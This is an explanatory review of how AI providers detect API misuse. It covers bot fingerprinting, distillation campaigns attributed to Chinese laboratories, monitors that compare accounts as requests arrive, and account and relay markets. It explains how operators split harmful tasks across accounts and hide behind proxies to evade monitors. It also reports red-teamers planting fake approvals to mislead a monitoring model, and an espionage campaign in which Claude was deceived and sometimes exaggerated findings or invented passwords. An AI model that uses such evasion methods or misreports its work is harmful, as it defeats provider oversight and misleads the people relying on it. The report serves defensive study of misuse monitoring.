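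It is harder for a bot to falsify all its attributes consistently than to falsify one. A bot that claims to be an iPhone also has to report a screen size that iPhones have, and its clock should match the country of its network address. Bot-defence services therefore look for attributes that contradict each other.

### What independent tests found

Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues (2020) tested commercial bot-defence services in *Web Runner 2049*. They listed 15 services in 2017, so the products are an older generation. They built bots with tools ranging from plain Python scripts to a real Safari browser controlled by a program, then sent them to their own test site and to sites run by the services' customers. The simplest bots failed on more than 75% of the protected sites. Bots that used browsers less popular for automation, such as Safari on a Mac or Chrome on an Android phone, got through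 on up to 82%.

The services seem to have recognised familiar tools better than automation itself. One service gave the automated Safari a risk score of only 17 out of 100, even though it logged in to an account whose owner had never used Safari or an Apple device. Browsers controlled by Selenium, a common automation tool, scored 70 to 88, and PhantomJS, an older tool, scored 100. PhantomJS did worse than even plain Python scripts, which cannot run a page's code. Amin Azad and colleagues suggest that the services knew PhantomJS well because bot operators had used it so much.

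Another service used a limit on login requests to stop password guessing after five attempts, without a fingerprinting script. However, the service let in every bot that already had the right password.

In *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested two bot-detection services, DataDome and BotD. They bought traffic from 20 sellers who promised realistic visitors, and gave each seller a different secret web address, so any request to those addresses had to come from a bot. Of 507,080 requests over three months in 2023, DataDome caught 55% and BotD caught 47%, although both advertise an accuracy of at least 99%. The results varied greatly by seller, with DataDome catching 97% of one large seller's traffic and 20% of another's.

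Many of the bots falsified their attributes carelessly. iPhones come in 12 screen resolutions, but the supposed iPhones in this traffic had 83. One seller promised visitors from Europe. More than 99% of its network addresses matched that claim, but only 56% of the browsers had a European time zone. Venugopalan and colleagues turned such contradictions into rules, some comparing attributes within one request and others comparing requests from the same device or address over time.

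| Service | Share of bot requests caught | With rules for single requests | With rules for changes over time | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 55.4% | 76.0% | 56.5% | 76.9% |
| BotD | 47.1% | 70.3% | 48.1% | 70.9% |

Almost all of the improvement came from rules that check single requests. The rules for changes over time relied partly on a cookie to recognise a device, and a bot can delete its cookies. When the researchers derived the rules from 80% of the traffic and tested them on the rest, detection fell by less than half a percentage point. But both parts came from the same 20 sellers, so the test doesn't show how well the rules would detect traffic from a new seller.

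The rules also flagged about 3% of 2,206 requests from students at the researchers' university, and every request from Tor, a browser that hides its user's location. A 3% false positive rate may be tolerable on a website where half the requests come from bots, because with 77% recall, about 96% of the flags would be correct. If only one request in 1,000 were abusive, about 2% of the flags would be correct at the same rates.

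### What is left when a program calls an API

| Signal | Available at an API? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Yes | Proxies supply new addresses, and a relay shows only its own |
| Encryption handshake | Yes | Everyone who uses the same programming library has a similar one |
| Label naming the client software | Yes | Any program can forge it |
| Screen, fonts and other browser attributes | No | No browser runs the provider's script |
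| Mouse movement and typing | No | The program sends finished text |
| Timing of requests | Yes | Honest customers also run scheduled jobs |
| Payment details | Yes | Operators use virtual or stolen cards |
| Prompt template | Yes | Unrelated customers use the same tools and examples |
| Task mix | Yes | An operator can hide its own tasks among other people's |
| Contradictions between attributes | Yes, but fewer | Company gateways produce innocent ones |

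The prompt template is the fixed text a program repeats around changing questions or data. The task mix is what an account asks for over time, such as mostly coding or mostly grading answers. Most websites have no close equivalent to either, so an API provider gains these signals even though it loses others.

Some browser signals are still available. A customer usually opens an API account and creates its key on a web page, where the provider can examine the browser, although that may be the last time it sees one. Providers can also collect browser signals from people who use their chat websites. This matters for distillation because Chinese AI companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). A coding agent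 on the user's computer can collect client-side signals too, as the Claude Code marker did.

A provider can still look for contradictions. For example, a request labelled as coming from the provider's own Python library should normally have a Python handshake. If it doesn't, a relay may have passed it on, but so may a company gateway that routes all staff requests through one server. Such a company resembles the Tor users, whose legitimate software also produced contradictions.

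Payment details are more useful at an API than on many websites because API use costs money, but operators can hide them too. According to Anthropic's September 2026 report, Alibaba's largest known pool of accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards (card numbers a bank can issue for a single purpose). These hide the address and payment signals in the table. Anthropic still connected the accounts, but it doesn't say which signals it used.

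The prompts used by the fake dating-app network in the same report looked like ordinary role-play, so no single conversation revealed the fraud. But they told Claude never to admit that it was automated, to deflect requests for video calls, and to move through a fixed series of conversational stages. Instructions that specific could link accounts even if no account looks harmful alone. Anthropic also published the address of the US proxy that carried the network's API traffic, so such addresses remain useful against operators who reuse them.

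Exact wording is a weak fingerprint once an operator expects prompts to be compared. The dating-app operators had already varied the names in their code across more than 20 apps to get around app stores' similarity checks. They could also have had a model reword their prompts. The mix of tasks is harder to change because the operator needs the answers. A laboratory that wants to copy a model's coding ability has to collect a lot of coding answers, however it phrases the questions.

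### Three campaigns traced to named laboratories

Anthropic used several of the surviving signals in the distillation cases it published in February 2026. It has built behavioural fingerprinting systems to detect distillation but gives no detection or false positive rates, so these cases are the main public evidence of how well the method works.

DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Its accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as load balancing, or spreading work over many accounts to get more done, keep running if one account fails, and avoid detection.

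The task mix was also unusual. Some prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it. Others had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which can help train another model. Still others asked for censorship-safe versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. An ordinary company might want any one of these, but the combination suggests someone training a chatbot for the Chinese market.

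Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered a wider range of work, including coding, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. MiniMax, which ran the largest campaign, concentrated on coding and the use of software tools.

Such patterns can link accounts without revealing who controls them. To identify the laboratories, Anthropic relied heavily on request metadata, the information that accompanies a prompt, which pointed to individual staff at DeepSeek and Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also used evidence about infrastructure and timing. It says it has high confidence in all three attributions.

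Metadata that matches named employees is much better evidence of who is using an account than a shared payment card. A relay may pay for thousands of accounts and use them for unrelated customers, so the card may identify only the relay. Anthropic later found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so attributing everything in that pool to one company would have been partly wrong.

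Anthropic doesn't say which metadata fields it compared or how many accounts had a match. Someone could forge a field, but they would have had to imitate the right people and run an expensive campaign that suited the laboratory's needs. A more realistic risk is that Anthropic identified some accounts correctly and then grouped too many others with them because they shared a relay.

Other organisations have made similar accusations. TechInformed reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models in a memo to a US congressional committee on 12 February, 11 days before Anthropic's post. In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax among six companies that had extracted data from American models. These accusations support Anthropic's general claim, but the agencies may have relied partly on the AI companies' own findings.

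#### Replies and doubts

None of the three companies appears to have given a detailed public answer to the February evidence. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes no reply from any of them in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*. He found the online reaction sceptical, but mostly because critics thought Anthropic was being hypocritical. It had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's conduct, but it isn't evidence about who controlled the accounts.

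In July, US officials accused Moonshot of building its new Kimi K3 model with data from Anthropic's Fable 5. The clearest retort came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. He joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 came out on 15 July. This is a good argument against Moonshot having trained all of K3 on Fable's answers. It doesn't rule out a smaller contribution late in training, and Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on 9 June. It also doesn't address the February campaign, which involved earlier Claude models.

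Moonshot had not responded publicly to the accusations about K3, according to IIPLA's *China Denies US Allegations*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected them in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries.

Shen reports that several outside experts also doubted the claims about K3, calling them "political" or "reckless". They noted that officials had offered no evidence and said that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. When Anthropic accused Alibaba in June, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quoted Tian Feng, who attributed the accusation to anxiety about losing technological dominance. The article appeared in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, and Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic later accused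 of buying transcripts of Claude conversations.

Most of these objections concern whether distillation is theft or whether it explains the quality of Chinese models. Answering those questions wouldn't show whether Anthropic matched the accounts to the right laboratories, which outsiders can't check without the metadata. Anthropic says it gave technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. It published domains, a network address and the names of app packages for the dating-app network, but no comparable list for the distillation campaigns. Such a list would help outsiders check the attribution, but the laboratories would also learn from it what to change.

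### Why unrelated customers look alike

A coding agent adds its own long instructions and descriptions of the model's tools to whatever the developer types, so two unrelated developers can send requests that are identical for thousands of words. Their requests may also have the same software label and handshake, and the timing may be similar because the agent alternates between calling the model and running commands. Customers who copy a provider's sample code or a popular prompt from a tutorial also resemble each other.

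It is easy to overestimate how much a match proves when several signals come from the same software. Suppose a provider has a million accounts and 5% of them use the same coding agent. Those 50,000 accounts would all match on handshake, label, instructions and tool descriptions, because the agent produces all four. An analyst who treated the four as independent signals, each with a 5% chance of matching, would expect only about six accounts to match on all of them by coincidence (0.05⁴ × 1,000,000).

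A provider can reduce this problem by removing the text that a known tool adds and comparing only what the customer wrote. It can also give more weight to signals that the tool doesn't control, such as payment details and the hours when an account is active. An unusual instruction that recurs in hundreds of accounts is better evidence that they are linked than a popular one that recurs in thousands. Methods for grouping accounts that don't allow for shared tools will mostly find people who use the same software.

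Distillers can also make their traffic look ordinary by using real customers' requests. In February, Anthropic said that the volume, structure and focus of distillers' prompts differed from normal use. But its September report describes DeepSeek searching its own customers' requests for text that revealed the use of tools such as Claude Code and OpenCode, then secretly forwarding some of those requests to Claude. These requests resembled normal use because ordinary developers had written them.

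Moonshot did something similar through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Xiaomi replayed its users' saved coding sessions through more than 1,500 fraudulent accounts. In such cases the provider can learn little about the operator from the mix of tasks, and has to rely more on how the accounts pay, connect and divide the work. The prompts may still contain some signs of copying, such as Alibaba's fixed instruction to write out the reasoning, but only if the operator changes the requests before forwarding them.

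## Can misuse spread across many accounts be detected?

If an operator pays, connects and writes prompts differently on every account, a provider has few signs left that link them. The task itself may still link the accounts, because all the answers have to serve one purpose, but its parts often look unrelated. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the harmless example of someone who builds a robot and asks separately about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. Someone who read only the battery question would not know it was about a robot.

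An operator can split a harmful task in the same way. Each part looks like something honest customers ask for, so a monitor that checks one conversation at a time has no good basis for flagging it. The operator then combines the answers on their own computer, where the provider can't see the result.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much harder misuse is to detect when a harmful task is split into parts. They tested the guard model Llama Guard 3 on biology questions and scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on ordinary jailbreaks and 0.60 on the parts of split tasks. After the researchers trained it on examples of the same attacks, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76.

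A harmful task split into parts is hard to stop in time even when one conversation contains all the parts. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work. Some were very good at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. But all of them did poorly when the first flag had to come after the agent's first harmful step and before it completed the goal.

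### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and reports that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

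The group built a program that divided each intrusion into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. The program tracked the whole attack and combined the results from different sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, although it sometimes exaggerated its findings or invented passwords.

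Anthropic writes that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) says Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. That is plausible, but Anthropic's report doesn't explain how the company connected the sessions or how the group divided its work among accounts.

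The case shows that a provider can detect a divided task in real traffic, at least when the operator sends requests quickly. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several a second, a pace that Anthropic says human hackers could not match. (Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day.) An operator who spread the same requests over more accounts and several weeks would have been much harder to notice. Anthropic said after the campaign that it was still working on ways to detect large distributed attacks.

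This evidence comes from a deployed service but doesn't include a detection rate. Published tests of specific detection methods have used simulated AI traffic or, in one case, old Amazon reviews to which researchers had added fake accounts.

### What fake-account detection did first

Social networks and review sites faced coordinated accounts long before AI companies did. One way they detect them is to draw a graph in which each account is a point and lines join accounts that are friends or have something else in common. Fake accounts can befriend each other freely but have more trouble befriending real people, so they tend to form a dense cluster with few lines to everyone else.

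Another approach looks for lockstep behaviour. If 200 accounts like the same 50 pages within a few hours, they probably have the same operator, even if each account looks unremarkable on its own. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) cites work on both approaches from more than a decade ago, including *CopyCatch* (2013), a lockstep detector for social networks.

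API customers don't befriend each other, so a provider has to link accounts through shared payment cards, addresses or prompt templates, some of which also connect strangers who use the same software. Lockstep detection suits distillation, in which many accounts do similar work at the same time, as DeepSeek's did. It is much less useful when a task is split across accounts, because each account may ask for something different.

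### A monitor that compares accounts as requests arrive

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed a stateful monitor for split tasks. It relies on the parts of an attack keeping subtle similarities that come from their common goal, even when the operator disguises each part. For every new request, it goes through five steps:

1. **Score.** An ordinary monitor rates the request and the conversation so far from 0 to 1 for suspiciousness.
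2. **Embed.** Another model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. **Assign.** The system compares this embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of earlier conversations, from all users. The request joins the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. **Accumulate.** The cluster stores its suspicious conversations, without exact duplicates, in order of their scores.
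5. **Escalate.** If there is enough evidence, a second language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier conversations from the cluster, and decides whether to allow or refuse the request.

The last step runs if the request's own score is high, but not high enough for an outright refusal. It also runs if the cluster has collected several moderately suspicious conversations whose highest scores add up to more than a set threshold.

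For example, suppose the ordinary monitor refuses any request that scores above 0.9, and the second model compares the conversations in a cluster once there are five with a total score of at least 2.5. If five accounts each send one request that scores 0.5, the ordinary monitor allows all five, but the fifth brings the total to 2.5 and the second model compares them. The second model is instructed to treat suspicious steps in several different sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one.

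#### What each request costs

The system has to do all this before the customer gets an answer, so the cost per request matters. In words, it is the cost of the first score, plus the cost of comparing the request with every cluster, plus the cost of the second model if the request goes that far. In symbols,

*T*ₜ = O(1) + O(*d* *M*ₜ + *M*ₜ log *M*ₜ) + *q*ₜ *C*

Here *d* is the number of values in an embedding, *M*ₜ is the number of clusters when request *t* arrives, and *C* is the computation needed to run the second model. The value of *q*ₜ is 1 if request *t* reaches that model and 0 otherwise. O(...) means that the computation grows no faster than a fixed multiple of what is in the brackets, so O(1) computation stays within a fixed limit however much traffic there is. The term *M*ₜ log *M*ₜ comes from sorting the clusters by similarity.

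Comparing a new request with clusters instead of individual conversations saves computation. Suppose an embedding has 1,000 values and the provider has grouped a million stored conversations into 2,000 clusters. Comparing the request with every conversation would take a billion multiplications, while comparing it with every cluster would take two million. Regrouping all the conversations for each request would take about a million times as long as comparing the request with every conversation.

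In the simulation, about 99% of requests had almost no added delay, because they never reached the second model. The rest waited noticeably longer.

### How much the comparison helped

In the test attack, a supervising AI model split hacking exercises into ordinary-looking engineering tasks and gave them to separate agents that appeared to belong to different users. In a first comparison, a standard monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks at modest false positive rates, but nearly all the attacks that split a task within one conversation.

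Brown and colleagues then hid the attacks among 10 or 100 times as many benign conversations, taken from public records of coding agents and web chats. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with different benign samples. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, as their judge.

| Benign conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations wrongly refused |
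|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100, looser settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100, looser settings | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor did better throughout, and at the looser settings it caught as many attacks with fewer than half the wrongful refusals. It also caught them about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much benign traffic, it reduced the study's measure of time to detection from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Part of that reduction comes from catching more attacks, because the measure counts a missed attack as running to its end.

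An attack counts as caught in these figures if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests. A real attacker could reword the refused request or send it from another account, so a monitor that catches 85% of attacks may stop fewer than 85% of them.

Wrongful refusals would also be a serious problem for a large provider. At a rate of 1.47%, a service with a million benign conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. The true rate might be lower, because the benign sample included a lot of software work, which is easier to confuse with hacking than most conversations. But real attacks are probably much rarer than one conversation in 100.

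Brown and colleagues report that the monitor's advantage narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the results for 10 and 100 use different false positive rates. The narrowing is still to be expected, because each cluster collects more innocent requests that happen to look suspicious as benign conversations increase, and a provider has to raise the threshold to avoid sending them all to the second model.

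#### Two months of attacks on the monitor

Six testers spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user names. The test was demanding because the testers, unlike real operators, could see the suspicion scores and which cluster each request fell into.

The testers found two main weaknesses. First, changes in names and vocabulary could scatter one attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no single cluster contained enough evidence. Brown and colleagues responded by searching a group of related clusters instead of only the nearest. Second, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster for too long and made honest users' later requests look worse than they were. The final version therefore removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious examples.

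Some testers planted fake approvals in their text to mislead the second model. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). It also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks. People working on a jailbreak try many versions of it, often from new accounts, and the versions end up in the same cluster. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the flagging rate rose early and then levelled off. A monitor like this one could connect the trials of the laboratory that tried 12,000 techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning, even if each trial came from a different account. However, Brown and colleagues concede that an operator who works hard enough at disguising the parts of a task can still get some of it done.

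### Keeping evidence on each user

A provider can avoid much of this difficulty if it knows which requests come from the same person. In a 2025 study, Brown and colleagues tested a simpler monitor that keeps a separate file on each user. The file holds the 30 most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history, which ran to as many as 400 prompts in the test. If it held only the latest prompts, an operator could push the harmful ones out by sending harmless ones. With each new prompt, a model reads the file and judges the user.

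This helped some models more than others. The specially trained Llama Guard's AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, while that of the larger, general-purpose Llama 3 70B rose from 0.71 to 0.86. Mixing in many harmless prompts still raised the false positive rate considerably for every model tested.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user instead. Experts first list the components that a harmful project needs. For phishing, these might be a form that collects passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting a page. After each session, a model looks only at what the AI produced and ticks any components it finds. The system flags the user once the ticks cover a chosen share of any one project's list. Ticks are permanent, so harmless sessions can't dilute the evidence, and producing the same component again adds nothing.

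In a test with 336 simulated scenarios, the checklist had a recall of 75.0%, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. A third method, which gave a model the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, reached 72.0%. When the researchers added 25 copies of one session to the history, recall for the 20-message method fell from 59% to 43%, because the copies crowded out other messages. The checklist's recall fell less, from 73% to 66%.

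About 95% of the checklist's flags were correct, but roughly half of the scenarios were attacks. That implies a false positive rate of about 3.6%, which is too high for real traffic, where attackers are rare.

Permanent ticks could make this worse. A web developer who spends a year building login forms, email templates and hosting set-ups will eventually tick every box on the phishing list. The provider could let old ticks expire, but a patient operator could then wait until they do. The checklist also finds only projects that experts anticipated, and the test covered only phishing and incendiary devices.

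Both designs fail if the operator uses a new account for each part, because every file then contains only one or two harmless-looking requests. Isak and Dressman leave this problem to future work and suggest tracking payment cards or devices instead of user names. Brown and colleagues answer that changing accounts takes effort and may look unusual. They also cite the espionage campaign as evidence that banning accounts can disrupt a sophisticated operator, but Anthropic didn't publish enough about those accounts to show that monitoring each one separately would have been enough.

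### Looking for the effect before the accounts

Guo and colleagues start with the effect of fake reviews rather than with suspicious users. Each fake reviewer may behave normally, but together they have to change a product's ratings to achieve anything. The method first looks for batches of ratings that differ from a product's usual pattern, without using account names. It then checks which accounts appear repeatedly in those batches.

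For each batch *t*, the system calculates

*d*ₜ = distance(ratings in the batch, usual ratings) − distance expected by chance

The distance measures how many ratings would have to move, and how far, to turn one pattern into the other. Even honest batches differ a little from the usual pattern, so without the subtraction every active reviewer would gradually look guilty. An account's score is then

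*S* = sum over all batches of (the account's ratings in batch *t*) × *d*ₜ

An honest reviewer's positive and negative values should roughly cancel, while those of an account that repeatedly takes part in manipulation add up.

Guo and colleagues tested this on existing Amazon reviews. In batches of 30 reviews, they changed six ratings to five stars and assigned the changed reviews to invented accounts. They varied only the number of reviews per invented account.

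| Reviews per invented account | AUC |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.626 |
| 8 | 0.706 |
| 16 | 0.797 |

With one review per account, the score was no better than guessing, even though the ratings were just as distorted. Some of the improvement with more reviews per account could simply reflect how active the accounts were. A stricter comparison therefore matched each invented account with an innocent one that had exactly the same activity, and the AUC was 0.744 at eight reviews each.

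Combining the score with a measure of how often the same accounts acted together worked better than using either alone. In a test that mixed both kinds of coordination, the combination raised the AUC from 0.750 to 0.874. This suggests the method would be most useful as an addition to lockstep detection.

The method was less effective at finding accounts in a large population. Among about 1.68 million real reviewers, investigators working down the list of scores would have had to check 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones. Working down a list of the most active accounts would have taken only 907 checks, because few real reviewers in the data had written as many as eight reviews. Small manipulations could also make the scores misleading. In one test, changing three ratings per batch made the ratings look more normal than before, so the invented accounts scored lower than the innocent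 ones.

Guo and colleagues did not test AI traffic, and the idea would probably transfer only to some kinds of misuse. A distillation campaign of several million exchanges might noticeably change the mix of tasks a model receives, especially just after a release. A break-in that takes a few hundred requests would not, because the harm occurs on the victim's computers and the requests barely change the provider's totals. The study also excludes operators with disposable accounts, who are the hardest problem for an AI provider.

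### When honest customers ask for the same parts

Any monitor is limited when the accounts have nothing visible in common. Sun and colleagues illustrate this with two situations. In one, three strangers each ask for a different piece of code and use it honestly. In the other, one person controls all three accounts and combines the pieces into something harmful. If the requests, times and account details are the same in both, no analysis of them can tell the two situations apart. A more intelligent monitor could analyze each piece better but still couldn't determine who ends up with it.

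"Lessons from Bot Management for Monitoring Misuse of AI Model APIs" uses a simulation with 91 hacking tasks to test an adapted version of the cluster-based monitor designed by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. The monitor was very good at separating requests for pieces of these tasks from unrelated traffic (an AUC of 0.97). But after the researchers removed a telltale phrase from the innocent requests, it was no better than guessing at separating attackers from honest customers who wanted the same pieces. At settings meant to block no more than 1% of those customers' requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones, it stopped no attacks.

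The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because their tests differed. Brown and colleagues used ordinary coding and chat as their benign traffic, so an attacker's requests stood out somewhat. Sun and colleagues deliberately gave each of the attacker's requests at least ten innocent counterparts and allowed fewer wrongful blocks. Neither study shows how often honest customers ask for the same pieces in real traffic, which probably varies a great deal. Code that sends email has many honest uses, while a specialised step in work on a dangerous pathogen has few, so a monitor has a better chance of detecting misuse in the pathogen work.

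For an attacker who makes only one attempt at each piece, Sun and colleagues worked out the best result that any monitor could achieve if it can't tell the attacker's request from its innocent counterparts:

share of attacks that succeed = 1 − *B* ÷ *D*, or 0 if *B* is larger than *D*

*B* is the number of innocent requests the provider is willing to block, and *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. Suppose the 91 tasks consist of 365 pieces and each piece has one innocent counterpart. The monitor can stop a task by blocking one of its pieces, but it must block that piece's innocent counterpart equally often. Stopping every attack therefore means blocking 91 of the 365 innocent requests, or about 25%. Halving the number of successful attacks means blocking about 12%.

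A provider can stop attacks while blocking far fewer innocent requests if honest customers have a recognisable history. If innocent requests for a piece came repeatedly from the same established accounts, while the attacker used new ones, a monitor could be strict only with new accounts. With the innocent requests that Sun and colleagues collected, an ideal monitor of this kind stopped every one-attempt attack while blocking about 0.8% of innocent requests, compared with 17.5% when honest customers also used new accounts.

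That advantage shrinks if the attacker can try again. Even with established honest customers, 37% of attacks succeeded when the attacker had two attempts at each piece, and 92% succeeded with 16. To solve this, the provider needs evidence from outside the requests about who controls the accounts, or a way to make each new account so expensive that the attacker can't afford many attempts. Making the monitor better at interpreting requests can't solve the problem.

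## Why do banned operators come back, and what raises their costs?

A ban closes an account, but its operator can get another, and usually will if a new account costs less than the access is worth. A provider can discourage this by making accounts more expensive to get, or by closing them sooner so that the operator gets less out of each.

Replacing banned accounts can cost little. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, 16 attempts at each piece of a hacking task were usually enough. The tasks had about four pieces on average, so an attacker who used a new account for every attempt would need at most 64 accounts for a typical task. At $5 each, 64 accounts would cost $320.

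### What researchers learned by buying accounts

*Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (Thomas, McCoy and colleagues, 2013) is the most detailed study of an account market. With Twitter's permission, the researchers bought 121,027 fraudulent Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months. The median price was four cents. They spent a little over $5,000 in all, according to Krebs on Security (2013).

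The merchants used software to register accounts in bulk, then sold them to spammers. They delivered 70% of orders within a day. Most merchants sold from stock, and the typical account was 31 days old when the researchers bought it. Merchants advertised the age of their accounts because Twitter wanted stronger evidence before it closed an older one. An AI provider that is strict only with new accounts could expect sellers to hold accounts until they are older.

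Twitter mostly caught fake accounts by what they did, such as sending spam, so it had little evidence against an account that nobody had used yet. It eventually closed only 8% of the purchased accounts that stayed dormant. Twitter had no large set of unused accounts that were certainly fake and came from known sellers, but the researchers built one by buying accounts.

The researchers used these to identify patterns in the behaviour of each merchant's software. It combined letters and digits in names in a regular way, skipped steps that people often take after signing up, and took a characteristic time to fill in the registration form (no more than a second for one merchant). A detector built from these patterns recognised 95% of the purchased accounts. It also flagged several million others registered over the previous year, and almost all of the 4,800 that the researchers checked by hand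 were fraudulent. In typical months, the 27 merchants had registered 10% to 20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

#### How the merchants recovered

Twitter then closed the accounts the detector had found. The owners of only 0.08% of them asked for reinstatement, and 93% of those requests were for fraudulent accounts. The number of appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many honest people a company has banned.

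The researchers immediately placed new orders with ten merchants. Of the 14,067 accounts they received, 90% no longer worked. "All of the stock got suspended", one merchant explained. Two weeks later, the researchers received another 6,879 accounts, of which 54% did not work.

Thomas and colleagues saw no appreciable rise in prices after the mass closure, but if buyers got no replacements for dead accounts, each working account became more expensive. At four cents per account, with 90% dead, a working account at first cost 40 cents, ten times as much as before. Two weeks later, with 54% dead, it cost about nine cents, still about twice the original price.

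Twitter's own logs show how many accounts it closed but not what a replacement costs, which researchers learned by buying accounts regularly. The purchases also showed when their detector was going out of date. Several merchants changed their registration software around October and January, and a detector trained only on earlier purchases missed many of the new accounts. The researchers ran their detector only on past registrations, because merchants who learned how it worked could have changed their software.

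Buying accounts for research pays the people who make them. The researchers spent little compared with the $127,000 to $459,000 that the merchants earned from Twitter accounts in a year. Some merchants also cheated by reselling 6% of the accounts that the researchers had already bought.

An AI provider could try something similar with relays. A relay's customers never see the account behind the model they use, so the provider would have to send a prompt containing a random phrase through the relay and then search its own logs for that phrase. If the relay picked an account at random from 20,000 for each prompt, 1,000 prompts would expose about 975 accounts. The relay could limit this exposure by keeping each customer on a few accounts, and the method fails if the relay secretly answers with a different model.

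### The market for AI accounts

The trade in AI access is more complicated than the trade in Twitter accounts, because most customers buy answers and leave the accounts to someone else. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a chain of separate businesses. Suppliers sell accounts, phone numbers and means of payment. Relays pool the accounts and replace any that AI providers close. The customers include students, individual programmers, companies and smaller resellers. Almost nobody runs the whole chain, so when an AI provider shuts down one relay, another can use the same suppliers and serve the same customers.

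Relays typically charge 70% to 90% less than the official price. Qian and Okta, which sells login and identity software, both report discounts in that range. Customers in China also use relays because they can't buy from Anthropic directly and can pay a relay in yuan through a familiar app.

Some of the discount comes from free credits that providers give new customers to try a service. Other relays share one flat-rate subscription among several people or misuse discounts meant for universities. Some pay with stolen cards, so someone else bears the cost. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, which found that relays also send requests through companies' unprotected customer-support bots.

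A relay can also cheat its customers by answering with a cheaper model. Qian cites an audit of 17 relays in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with 84% for the real model. Finally, relays can save their customers' conversations and sell them as training data. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays make their real profit this way, but she could not verify it. Anthropic later reported that SenseTime had bought such transcripts, and that MiniMax had set up its own relay through a shell company, apparently to collect them. A relay that makes money from transcripts can charge less for access than it pays.

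#### How much a relay can pay for an account

Free credits show roughly what an account is worth to a relay. Okta found a relay with fewer than 900 users that openly explained its method. It collected accounts on Amazon's cloud service, which sells access to Claude, that each came with $100 in free credit, and it charged customers 5% to 15% of the official price. Each account therefore brought in between $5 and $15. If getting an account cost more than that, the relay would have to raise its prices or close.

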